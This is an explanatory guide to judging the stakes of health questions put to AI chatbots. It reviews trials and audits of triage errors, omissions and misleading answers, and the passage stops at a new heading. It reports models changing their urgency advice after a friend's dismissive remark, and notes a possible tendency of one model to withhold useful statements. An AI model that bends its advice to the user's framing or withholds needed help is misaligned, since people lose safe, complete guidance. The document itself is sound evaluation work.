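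Fantl and McGrath first suppose that the stakes make no difference to knowledge. If Keith knows in the first case that the bank will be open on Saturday, he knows it in the second too. He also knows that if it will be open, waiting until then is the best option. So he knows that waiting will turn out best, and a person who knows which option will turn out best should take it. But with the cheque about to bounce, Keith should obviously go in and ask. They conclude that he doesn't know in the second case that the bank will be open. One could avoid this conclusion by insisting that knowledge always requires certainty, but then people would know very little. Fantl and McGrath's conclusion also implies that someone who has checked more carefully can fail to know what a less informed person knows, just because the first has more at stake, and they admit this is hard to accept.

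Other philosophers deny that knowing something is always enough to justify acting on it. *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* explores two versions of this view. In the first, Keith's knowledge that the bank will be open gives him a reason to wait, but the stakes defeat that reason. In the second, the reason stands, but acting on it would show bad character. Dartmouth's *What is Knowledge?* (2022), a student essay, describes a similar reply by the philosopher Reed. In the essay's example, Sasha and Jamie both know that a cake is free of nuts, but only Jamie can safely eat it, because Sasha has more to lose and so needs a higher degree of knowledge.

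Both sides agree that Keith should go into the bank, so nobody has to settle the debate before sorting a question. But the view that stakes change only what one should do fits AI answers better. If a chatbot answers a certain kind of question correctly 97 times in 100, that rate is the same whether the person asking is writing a quiz or mixing a baby's medicine. Three wrong answers in a hundred can be acceptable for a quiz, but the parent still needs to read the label, even if they think the chatbot is probably right or claim to know the dose.

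The word "stakes" can mislead because it has more than one meaning. *What's A(t) Stake?* (Baumann, 2024) separates the stakes of events, of knowledge and of actions. Sorting questions depends on the stakes of actions, meaning what happens when someone acts on the answer. Tsunamis are disasters, but a pupil given a wrong answer about what causes them may lose only a mark.

### Twelve questions from trivial to grave

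The table applies the procedure to twelve questions. "Depends" means that the right answer depends on the person, place or hour.

| Question | Worst plausible result | Can anyone undo it? | Would the error show in time? | Depends? | Others at risk? | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often should I wash my jeans? | Faded jeans | No, but it hardly matters | Yes | Hardly | No | Trivial |
| Why are there usually two high tides a day? | A lost mark in a test | Yes | Perhaps not | No | No | Trivial |
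| Do I need an umbrella today? | Wet clothes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Trivial |
| What is ibuprofen for? | A tablet that doesn't help | Usually | Yes, on the packet | No | No | Trivial |
| Which pillow helps with sleeping on one side in late pregnancy? | A bad night | Yes | Yes | A little | No | Trivial |
| How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? | Food poisoning | Usually | No | A little | Anyone who eats it | Borderline |
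| Should I see a doctor about a week-old cough? | Late treatment for pneumonia | Usually | Usually, as it gets worse | Yes | Perhaps | Borderline |
| Where does the jack go under my car? | The car crushes someone | No | No | Yes, on the model | Anyone helping | Grave |
| Which sleeping tablets are safe in pregnancy? | Lasting harm to the baby | No | No | Yes | The baby | Grave |
| Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin? | Fatal bleeding | Not always | Not reliably | Yes | No | Grave |
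| Is this mushroom I picked safe to eat? | Death | Not always | No | Yes, on the specimen | Anyone who eats it | Grave |
| When will the tide cover this causeway today? | Drowning | No | No | Yes | Passengers and rescuers | Grave |

A wrong answer to the second ibuprofen question could do more harm than a wrong answer to the first. The first question has the same answer for everyone, and it is printed on the packet. The second concerns warfarin, a medicine that slows blood clotting. Ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, so someone who takes both is more likely to bleed badly, and may not notice any sign of it at first. The right answer also depends on the person's other medicines and medical history, which a pharmacist or doctor can ask about. Questions about tides and questions about pregnancy also vary in risk, so sorting by topic doesn't work. A rule such as "never ask AI about medicines"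 would forbid harmless questions, and "it's fine for everyday topics" would allow the risky one about the car jack.

An answer's dependence on the place and hour matters when a wrong answer could do serious harm. Whether to take an umbrella depends on both, but the worst plausible result of a wrong answer is usually wet clothes. If the person asking is about to spend the day on an exposed ridge, the worst plausible result is more serious, and the question belongs with the one about the causeway.

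### Borderline questions and changes of subject

The details of the case usually decide how to sort a borderline question. A healthy adult who eats old rice will most likely be ill for a day or so and recover. The same rice could put a frail grandparent in hospital, and the grandparent didn't choose the risk. If a fit thirty-year-old has had a cough for a week, there is time to notice a wrong answer. A baby with the same cough, or anyone who is also short of breath, needs to see a nurse or doctor. When the person asking can't tell which case applies, it is sensible to follow the car engineers' rule and assume the worst one.

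A harder problem is that the procedure requires people to name the worst plausible result, and those most at risk may be unable to. Someone who has never heard that ibuprofen and warfarin interact would consider the question of whether to take them together as low-risk as the question of what ibuprofen is for. Google's test helps here, because a careful person would ask a pharmacist before mixing medicines even without knowing of a specific danger.

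A chatbot can also help sort a question if the person asks it what could go wrong before asking what to do. If it mentions a serious danger, the question should move to a higher-stakes category. A reply that mentions none shouldn't move the question to a lower one, because a model that is wrong about a dose may also be wrong about the danger.

A grave question can also come up in the middle of a routine conversation. Suppose a man's knee hurts after a day of gardening. He asks a chatbot what ibuprofen is for, whether to take it with food and whether a cold pack would help, and he gets sensible answers. Then he types, "My mum's knees are bad too, can she have the same?" His mother takes warfarin, but he doesn't mention it because he doesn't know that it matters. This is the grave question from the table in different words, but it sounds like his earlier questions, and after several good answers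 he has no reason to be wary.

He would miss this if he sorted his questions only once, at the start. People need to sort again when the conversation turns to a different person, when a new symptom or medicine comes up, and when they are about to act on what they have learned. The last is the most important for him to remember. Before he hands his mother a tablet, he can ask what would happen if the answer were wrong for her, and then ring her pharmacist.

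## Asking the question: what is lost between the person and the chatbot

The man who asked about the sore knee left out his mother's warfarin because he didn't know it mattered. A pharmacist would have asked what else she takes. With a chatbot, it is mostly the user who decides what to mention and what to take from the reply. Either choice can leave the user without the right answer, even when the model could have produced it.

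### The Oxford trial

The clearest evidence is a randomized trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The trial asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each, ranging from self-care to an ambulance. Four more doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that the symptoms suggested. Each scenario also included irrelevant details, such as the patient's degree course, so participants had to pick out the relevant ones.

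Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

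When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, a statistically significant difference.

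The course of action matters more for safety than the name of the condition, since someone who goes to hospital with a bleed in the brain doesn't need to know what it's called. But the models alone got the action wrong nearly half the time, so even perfect communication would have left many users with bad advice. The loss in communication is clearer with the conditions, which the models alone nearly always identified but most users still couldn't name after consulting them.

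### Where the answers went missing

The researchers also searched the conversations to see how often the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition at all:

| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The loss was 18 to 32 percentage points before the chatbot mentioned any relevant condition, and at least another 31 points between the conversation and the user's final answer.

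To find out why, Bean and colleagues closely read 30 conversations, one for each model in each scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed, and in seven of those 16 the user mentioned more symptoms later. One user given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones. Several users asked mainly closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other causes.

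The models made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, the chatbot began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a term that wasn't central to the case, which in one of them was "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number, although everyone in the trial lived in the UK. Users could sometimes correct the chatbot, as one did when Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms in a scenario about kidney-stone pain.

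Two people with the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), told GPT-4o about a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, one said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised immediate medical attention. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and advised rest in a dark, quiet room, which could have killed a real patient.

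Only one of the two users said that the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic sign of this kind of bleed. That makes the difference between the answers less mysterious than it looks, although Adam Mahdi, whose Oxford lab ran the trial, told Science News that nobody knows why such small changes made so much difference. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, so resting in a dark room was bad advice on either description. A doctor would have asked how quickly the pain began. The user who left that out had it in the scenario but didn't know it was the important fact.

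Even when a chatbot mentioned the right condition, users had trouble recognizing it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. Their shorter lists were also less likely to include a relevant condition, which explains some of the drop.

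The trial doesn't show why the control group did better at naming conditions. One possible reason is that a web page lists symptoms for readers to compare with their own, so they don't have to know in advance which ones to mention. The trial is also limited because participants were acting from a script. People with real headaches know more about them than a script can include, but they may be frightened or too ill to type much.

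### Newer models and better interviews

The data come from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Better medical knowledge alone would have done little to improve the results on identifying conditions, since the models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. To improve on these results, a newer model would have to be better at getting the facts from people or at making its answer clear to them.

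Google has tested the first of these on people with symptoms of their own. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots usually do, and the other four asked follow-up questions. Clinicians compared the chatbot's list of the five most likely causes with the diagnosis each participant had received from a doctor or other provider. The list included that diagnosis about 78% of the time when the chatbot followed the standard questions of a medical history, and 72% when it chose its own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. All four versions that asked follow-up questions were significantly more accurate than the one that let users lead.

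That is good evidence for asking questions first, although participants reported their own diagnoses and may have got some wrong. But the score depends on the model's list, and the Oxford users often missed a condition that the chatbot had mentioned.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), another Google trial, studied 802 adults who wanted to prepare for a medical appointment. Some used a Gemini 2.5 Flash chatbot that took them through the preparation in steps, and others used the same model with minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the preparation as comprehensive in 67.2% of the structured conversations they reviewed and 50.6% of the others. Among users who answered a survey, 73.8% felt prepared after the structured version, compared with 57.0% after the other version. However, the clinicians' and users'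 ratings did not correlate significantly, so feeling well prepared is poor evidence that the conversation covered what mattered.

Answering a chatbot's questions also takes patience. In interviews for *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), people valued a chatbot that asked for details, even when this delayed the answer by several turns, but they had set aside an hour for the session. In the trial by Tan and colleagues, about four in ten conversations ended before the preparation was complete, with or without the structure.

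Neither Google trial used a 2026 model. A Chinese trial closer to the Oxford design compared DeepSeek with an ordinary search engine, according to Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*. The trial enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, so its results will also be for an older model.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested current models in July 2026, but with scripted patients instead of people. They chose three models to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. One patient began, "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning." All three models replied with home care and warning signs for an upset stomach, and none asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines. Later messages revealed that the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, so ketoacidosis,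 a life-threatening complication, was possible. All three models recognized the danger once they had those facts.

Across four such cases, nine of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The exception was the patient who wrote only "chest hurt", to whom every model began with emergency warning signs and asked questions. A model may therefore accept a harmless explanation, such as food poisoning or a pulled muscle, if the patient's opening message includes one.

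Hua and colleagues then instructed the models to ask, before giving advice, the few questions most likely to change the urgency. None of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice. But when another model played the vomiting patient and revealed only what it was asked, diabetes didn't come up in any of three conversations until the patient mentioned the skipped insulin. Without the instruction, it came up in one of three. These samples are tiny, and simulated patients are poor substitutes for people. In the Oxford trial, simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real ones.

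### The man who replaced salt with bromide

Sometimes the missing fact is what the person plans to do with the answer. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3 mg. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

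The man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

His doctors never saw the conversation, so they don't know how he worded the question or whether the reply included a warning. They could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He told them he had read there that bromide can replace chloride, which they thought was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its reply also included bromide. The reply included a note that context matters, but it had no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

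If the man asked something similar, the answer may have been reasonable for another purpose. For example, some people disinfect hot tubs with bromine compounds instead of chlorine, but these compounds should not be used to season food. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of 15,555 real health conversations in four countries, points out that advice harmless for one user can also be dangerous for another. A dietitian would have asked the man what he wanted to replace chloride in and why he wanted to avoid it.

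Current chatbots seem to handle this question better. In October 2026, Illingworth, in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, asked four of them a version of it, along with five common health questions. None repeated the bromide mistake. Illingworth thought the answers were good but complained that they left things out in ways a reader couldn't see. This was one person's informal test, but omissions do make an answer harder to check, because a reader can look up sodium bromide before eating it but has nothing to look up when a warning is missing.

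### Rewriting a safety question

Someone asking about medicine can supply much of what a chatbot might fail to ask for. The man with the sore knee typed, "My mum's knees are bad too, can she have the same?" A better version would be:

> My mother is 78 and weighs 52 kg. Both her knees have ached for three weeks, and they're worse on the stairs. She hasn't fallen, and they aren't red, hot or swollen. She takes warfarin every evening and amlodipine for her blood pressure. She took 1 g of paracetamol at noon today. She has no allergies that I know of, and I don't know whether she has ever had a stomach ulcer. I'm deciding whether to give her one 200 mg ibuprofen tablet tonight. Before you answer, ask me about anything missing that could change your advice. Then tell me what could go wrong, who I should check with, and which official page covers this.

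The most important change is that he lists every medicine, so he doesn't have to know that warfarin is the dangerous one. He also includes her medical history and allergies without waiting for the chatbot to ask. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), a test of models in medical consultations, DeepSeek-V3 failed to ask about past medical history roughly 95% of the time, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, roughly 62%. The models often missed allergies too.

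Her weight matters little for a single ibuprofen tablet, but it would matter a great deal if the patient were a child. The times show how long the problem has lasted and when she last took something for it. He describes her knees without guessing at the cause, and he says what he is about to do. The man who ate bromide may never have told ChatGPT what he planned to do.

Fuller information tends to improve the answer. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, a study of patients with low back pain, both models generally did better with a structured questionnaire than with the patient's main complaint alone. The improvement in triage (sorting patients by the care they need) was significant only for ChatGPT 5.1.

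But he can only tell the chatbot what he knows. His mother may also take aspirin she buys herself, or he may have misremembered a dose. Asking the chatbot for questions may not bring out the fact that matters, as in the case of the patient with diabetes, and the model can still make a mistake when it has all the facts. He may also stop reading before he reaches the warning. Writing a careful message isn't worth the time when someone has a sudden, severe headache and needs an ambulance.

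He still needs to ring his mother's pharmacist, but he can read out the same details, and the pharmacist can ask to speak to her.

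## How often AI health answers are wrong, and how that is measured

A chatbot can get a health question wrong even when it has all the facts. Suppose a man asks whether his mother can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and he lists all her medicines, including warfarin. If the chatbot says the two drugs are safe together, it makes an error of commission, meaning that the answer contains something false or harmful. If it explains how ibuprofen eases sore knees but doesn't mention bleeding, it makes an error of omission. The chatbot can also make an error of urgency. If the mother has already taken the tablet and passed black stools, a sign of bleeding in the stomach, she needs a hospital today, and suggesting an appointment next week would be under-triage. Over-triage is the opposite error, such as sending her to hospital for ordinary stiffness.

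*The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in *eClinicalMedicine*, gives examples of errors from a test of four major chatbots. They recommended that infants drink water, left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage, and suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history. Most widely reported error rates count only some of these kinds of error.

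### The ChatGPT Health triage study

In the best-known result on urgency, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The figure comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), a test run between 9 and 11 January 2026, within days of the product's launch. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood tests and oxygen levels. The researchers made 16 variants of each of these 60 versions by changing the patient's race and sex, adding an obstacle to getting care, or adding a remark about how serious the symptoms were. ChatGPT Health answered each of the 960 variants in a new conversation.

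The prompt required it to choose one of four levels of care. Three physicians had set the right level for each vignette from clinical guidelines. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single right answer, and the headline figures come from these:

| Right level of care | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
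| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

When the AI was wrong about a home-care case, it always recommended more care than the patient needed (over-triage), in most cases a routine appointment and never the emergency department. In all 33 of its mistakes on emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The mistakes on emergencies are more serious because a missed emergency can kill the patient, while an unnecessary appointment wastes an afternoon.

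The 52% figure covers only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Each appeared in two vignettes with 16 variants each, which makes 32 answers per illness. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack 28 times (88%) and the ketoacidosis five times (16%), so the 52% is an average of two very different rates.

The asthma patient was a 36-year-old who had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. In the version with test results, the patient's blood also contained slightly too much carbon dioxide. ChatGPT Health identified this as an early sign of poor breathing but concluded that the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. Adding test results cut over-triage of home-care cases from 95% to 34% but didn't improve the answers to emergencies.

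In a separate test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 answers advised less urgent care than the case needed. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognizes textbook emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is developing. The results fit that explanation, but two illnesses are too few to establish it.

Other people's opinions also affected the answers. In the borderline vignettes, 13.3% of answers changed when the description included a remark such as a friend's view that the symptoms were nothing serious, compared with 3.3% without one. Nearly all the changed answers were still acceptable, but someone describing symptoms to a chatbot should leave out the family's opinions about how serious they are.

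### How the answer format changed the score

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object that this was an exam, which is not how people use a chatbot. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to pick a letter from A to D based only on the message, even if it would normally ask a question first. The team ran two experiments to see how much these constraints mattered, using general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region.

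The first experiment used an asthma case written for the study and changed only the form of the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 went from four to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from six to 25, while two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats. An early version of the paper reported only this experiment and suggested that natural conversation "rescues" the models' triage.

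The second experiment led them to withdraw that claim. They gave the original 60 vignettes, in four formats, to six models newer than the one behind ChatGPT Health. In two of the formats, each case was reworded as a patient might describe it, and a physician checked that the facts and urgency had not changed.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
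|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with exam instructions | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, without them | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The free-text format, which is closest to ordinary use, had the worst score on both measures, and its under-triage rate almost matches the original headline figure. But two AI judges first had to convert each free-text answer into a letter, and they counted advice such as "be seen today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" as "within 24 to 48 hours". All of the free-text under-triage was of this kind. Of the 48 free-text answers on the emergency vignettes, 34 made going to hospital depend on something the patient could check or report. A real patient could have replied, but the test ended after one message.

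This makes 52% a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. With the exact original prompt, the six models recommended hospital for every patient with ketoacidosis, and all eight of their mistakes were on the asthma case without test results. However, the models still underestimated the urgency of that case more than half the time in every format.

The reply has its own weakness, because it used only the plainest of the 16 variants of each vignette. ChatGPT Health made one mistake on those four, a much lower rate than 33 in 64. But in the asthma case without test results, the plainest variant was the only one of the 16 that it sent to the emergency department. Its answer changed with details that shouldn't have mattered, or by chance, and a test with one variant can't detect that.

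Doctors also disagreed about the asthma case. Ramaswamy and colleagues think no experienced clinician would delay. The physician who reviewed a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought prompt care outside the emergency department was defensible for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. In 15 of the reviewer's most contested cases, the reviewer's choice fell within the original study's acceptable range only six times. Some of the model errors these studies count therefore reflect disagreement among doctors.

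Someone whose inhaler isn't working doesn't have to settle this. The free-text advice in that case was to be seen within hours, whereas "within 24 to 48 hours" would permit a wait of two nights. Nobody has yet run a test in which the model can ask questions and the patient answers from a script, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues call the most important experiment still to be done.

### The *BMJ Open* audit

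Another widely reported figure, published by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, is that half of chatbots' answers to health questions are problematic. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers asked five chatbots 50 questions each in February 2025, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They classed an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance. Advice to buy a useless but harmless supplement could therefore count, as could advice that might injure someone.

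Two experts in each subject rated the answers. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that they found 49.6% of the answers problematic, 30% "somewhat" and 19.6% "highly". Of the 49 highly problematic answers, out of 250 in total, 40 were responses to open-ended questions. An open-ended question such as "Which supplements are best for overall health?" calls for a list, and any item on it can be wrong, while a closed question such as "Does 5G cause cancer?" has one right answer, which thousands of web pages state.

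That result is compatible with the Oxford trial, where closed questions gave the chatbots little chance to suggest other causes, because the two concern different tasks. Closed questions are better for confirming a particular fact, but people trying to find out what might be wrong do better with open ones.

The audit's error rates are probably higher than those in ordinary use today. The researchers chose subjects where misinformation is common and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the models as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2, which are all now old. Some questions, such as whether women will ever beat men in an elite marathon, had little to do with safety. ScienceAlert accepts that neutral wording would probably have produced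 fewer errors, but argues that the conditions were realistic because most people use free versions and don't word their questions carefully. This only partly answers the objection, because careless wording isn't the same as wording designed to mislead.

*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, from November 2026, found fewer errors in newer chatbots. Of 44 answers about an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist, eight contained something inaccurate or misleading, and none was potentially harmful. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of the eight, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. Wrist injuries attract far less misinformation than cancer diets do, so better models may explain only part of the difference.

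### Google's health summaries

In its January 2026 investigation of AI Overviews, the *Guardian* ran a range of health searches and showed the summaries to charities and medical experts. This is a good way to find bad answers, but it can't show how common they are. Search Engine Journal describes several of the bad answers. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and warned that following it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Another listed a pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer.

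Those are errors of commission, but the most disputed example was mainly one of omission. When someone searched for the normal range for liver blood tests, Google displayed a list of figures. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reports that the list did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, or warn that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. This is dangerous because many people with liver disease have no symptoms until a late stage, so someone who wrongly believes that a result is normal may not go back to the doctor (British Liver Trust, 2026).

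Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It also said the "vast majority" of AI Overviews are factual and helpful. It later said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate". By then it had removed the summaries for two of the liver searches.

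Google and the charities could both be right about the liver figures. A range can be accurate for one laboratory and one group of patients but mislead someone it doesn't fit. Google's clinicians checked whether the statements were true and whether good websites supported them. The charities were concerned with what a patient would do after reading them, which is the better test for a safety question.

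The removal solved little, because searching for "lft reference range" (LFT means liver function test) still brought up a summary, *The Independent* reported. The British Liver Trust had identified the problem in early 2025, so even this partial correction took most of a year. The *Guardian* also found that the same search could produce different summaries at different times, so a reader who returns to check an answer may not find it again.

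Search Engine Journal cites an analysis of 146 million Google results pages in which 44.1% of medical searches in the "Your Money or Your Life" category brought up an AI Overview, Google's AI-generated summary. In a survey of members of the Patient Information Forum, which represents organisations that produce health information, 49% had seen errors about their own subject in these summaries. This shows that specialists can easily find such errors, but not how often they occur, because a member who saw one error in a hundred summaries would have given the same reply as one who saw fifty.

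### What the answers leave out

Omissions may be a bigger danger than false statements. The strongest evidence comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), a benchmark that the researchers have since extended to models from 2026. They made 1,000 variants of 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting an antibiotic, by how much good or harm each would do. These ratings let the researchers count harm from leaving out a necessary action as well as from recommending a bad one.

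Following a model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so following even the worst model was safer. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Tools that retrieve medical sources for clinicians made the fewest errors. These cases came from doctors, though, and laypeople would often give less information.

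The same researchers gave 101 generalist physicians some of the cases. The physicians did better with AI than without it, but still scored below many of the models working alone. They often left out useful recommendations that the AI had made. In the Oxford trial, too, people's final decisions didn't always reflect the AI's good answers.

*IatroBench* (2026), another benchmark, used an AI judge to score answers separately for harm from what they said (commission) and harm from what they left out (omission). Higher scores are worse. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for commission and 1.13 for omission, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.60 and 2.28. GPT-5.2 may have learned to withhold useful statements along with dangerous ones, but the scores alone don't establish the cause.

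Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health did not reliably show its banner directing people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. For one patient who described such thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms, and in none of 16 when it also contained normal blood results. The blood results had no bearing on the danger, and a user could not have predicted that mentioning them would remove the banner. Of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, ten never triggered it.

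The same kinds of failure occur in real conversations. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, the study of 15,555 conversations, used another AI model to rate ChatGPT's replies for safety from 1 to 7. The most common score was 7, but about one conversation in five contained at least one reply scoring 3 or less, which the researchers count as high-risk. The share was 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms or existing conditions and 8% to 12% for general health information. The failures included giving unsafe doses, leaving out warnings and not referring people to professionals.

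When the researchers then gave the judge what each user had revealed in earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe turned out to be unsafe for the particular person. The ratings for fitness advice changed most.

The share of ChatGPT conversations rated high-risk rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and fell with GPT-5.2 in only two. People may have asked the newer models harder questions. Longer conversations also have more chances to be rated high-risk, because each conversation is scored by its worst reply. The ratings come from an AI judge and measure risk, not injury. One author read 128 of the conversations the judge had marked as high-risk and found a specific fault in every one, but nobody checked how many unsafe replies the judge had missed.

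Even products built for health have this problem. In a *Nature* study, Google's health agent outperformed the ordinary Gemini model, but 17% of the agent's summaries had safety gaps, as reported by Diaz (2026) in *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*.

### Why an average says little about rare grave errors

Most tests report the share of answers that are right, which counts every answer equally. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) show how this can mislead in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*. If 5% of medical notes record a certain condition, a model that always answers "negative" is right 95% of the time but misses every case.

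A dangerous chatbot can even have a higher average score than a safe one. Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms and ten of them need an ambulance. A chatbot that tells all ten to wait but advises the other 990 correctly scores 99%. One that identifies all ten emergencies but sends 100 of the others to appointments they don't need scores 90%.

The mix of cases can also distort an average in the other direction. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, from October 2026, six models chose the right level of care 89% of the time. They generally did well on emergencies, and more often confused cases that needed a routine appointment with those suited to home care. Half of the 50 vignettes were emergencies, a far higher share than among people who ask a chatbot about bladder problems. With a more typical mix, the same models would score lower even though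 they would recognize emergencies just as well.

A more useful test reports grave cases separately. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, did this for 150 answers per model to patients' questions about breathing problems, 50 of them on high-risk cases:

| Result | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
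| Right or acceptable urgency, all cases | 88.7% | 82.0% | 75.3% |
| Under-triage, all cases | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, high-risk cases | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Major safety error, high-risk cases | 8% | 14% | 22% |

High-risk cases made up a third of the test but more than half of each model's under-triaged cases. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases but 8% of the high-risk ones, so its overall rate understates the danger to a seriously ill person.

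Even separate figures for grave errors are uncertain when there are few such errors. ChatGPT-5.5 severely under-triaged one of the 50 high-risk cases, or 2%. If the cases were independent, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from well below 1% to about 11%. When a test finds no errors, a rough rule is that the true rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of cases. Finding no harmful advice in the 44 answers about wrists is therefore compatible with a rate of nearly 7%. To show that a model misses fewer than one emergency in 1,000, researchers would need to test it on about 3,000 varied emergencies and find no misses. The ChatGPT Health study had 64 answers on its two main emergencies and 128 on the textbook ones, and many of those were about variants of the same patient. Wu and colleagues say that experts who review a sample of a model's answers can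 judge the harm in that sample but can't systematically find rare severe failures.

### From test scores to real decisions

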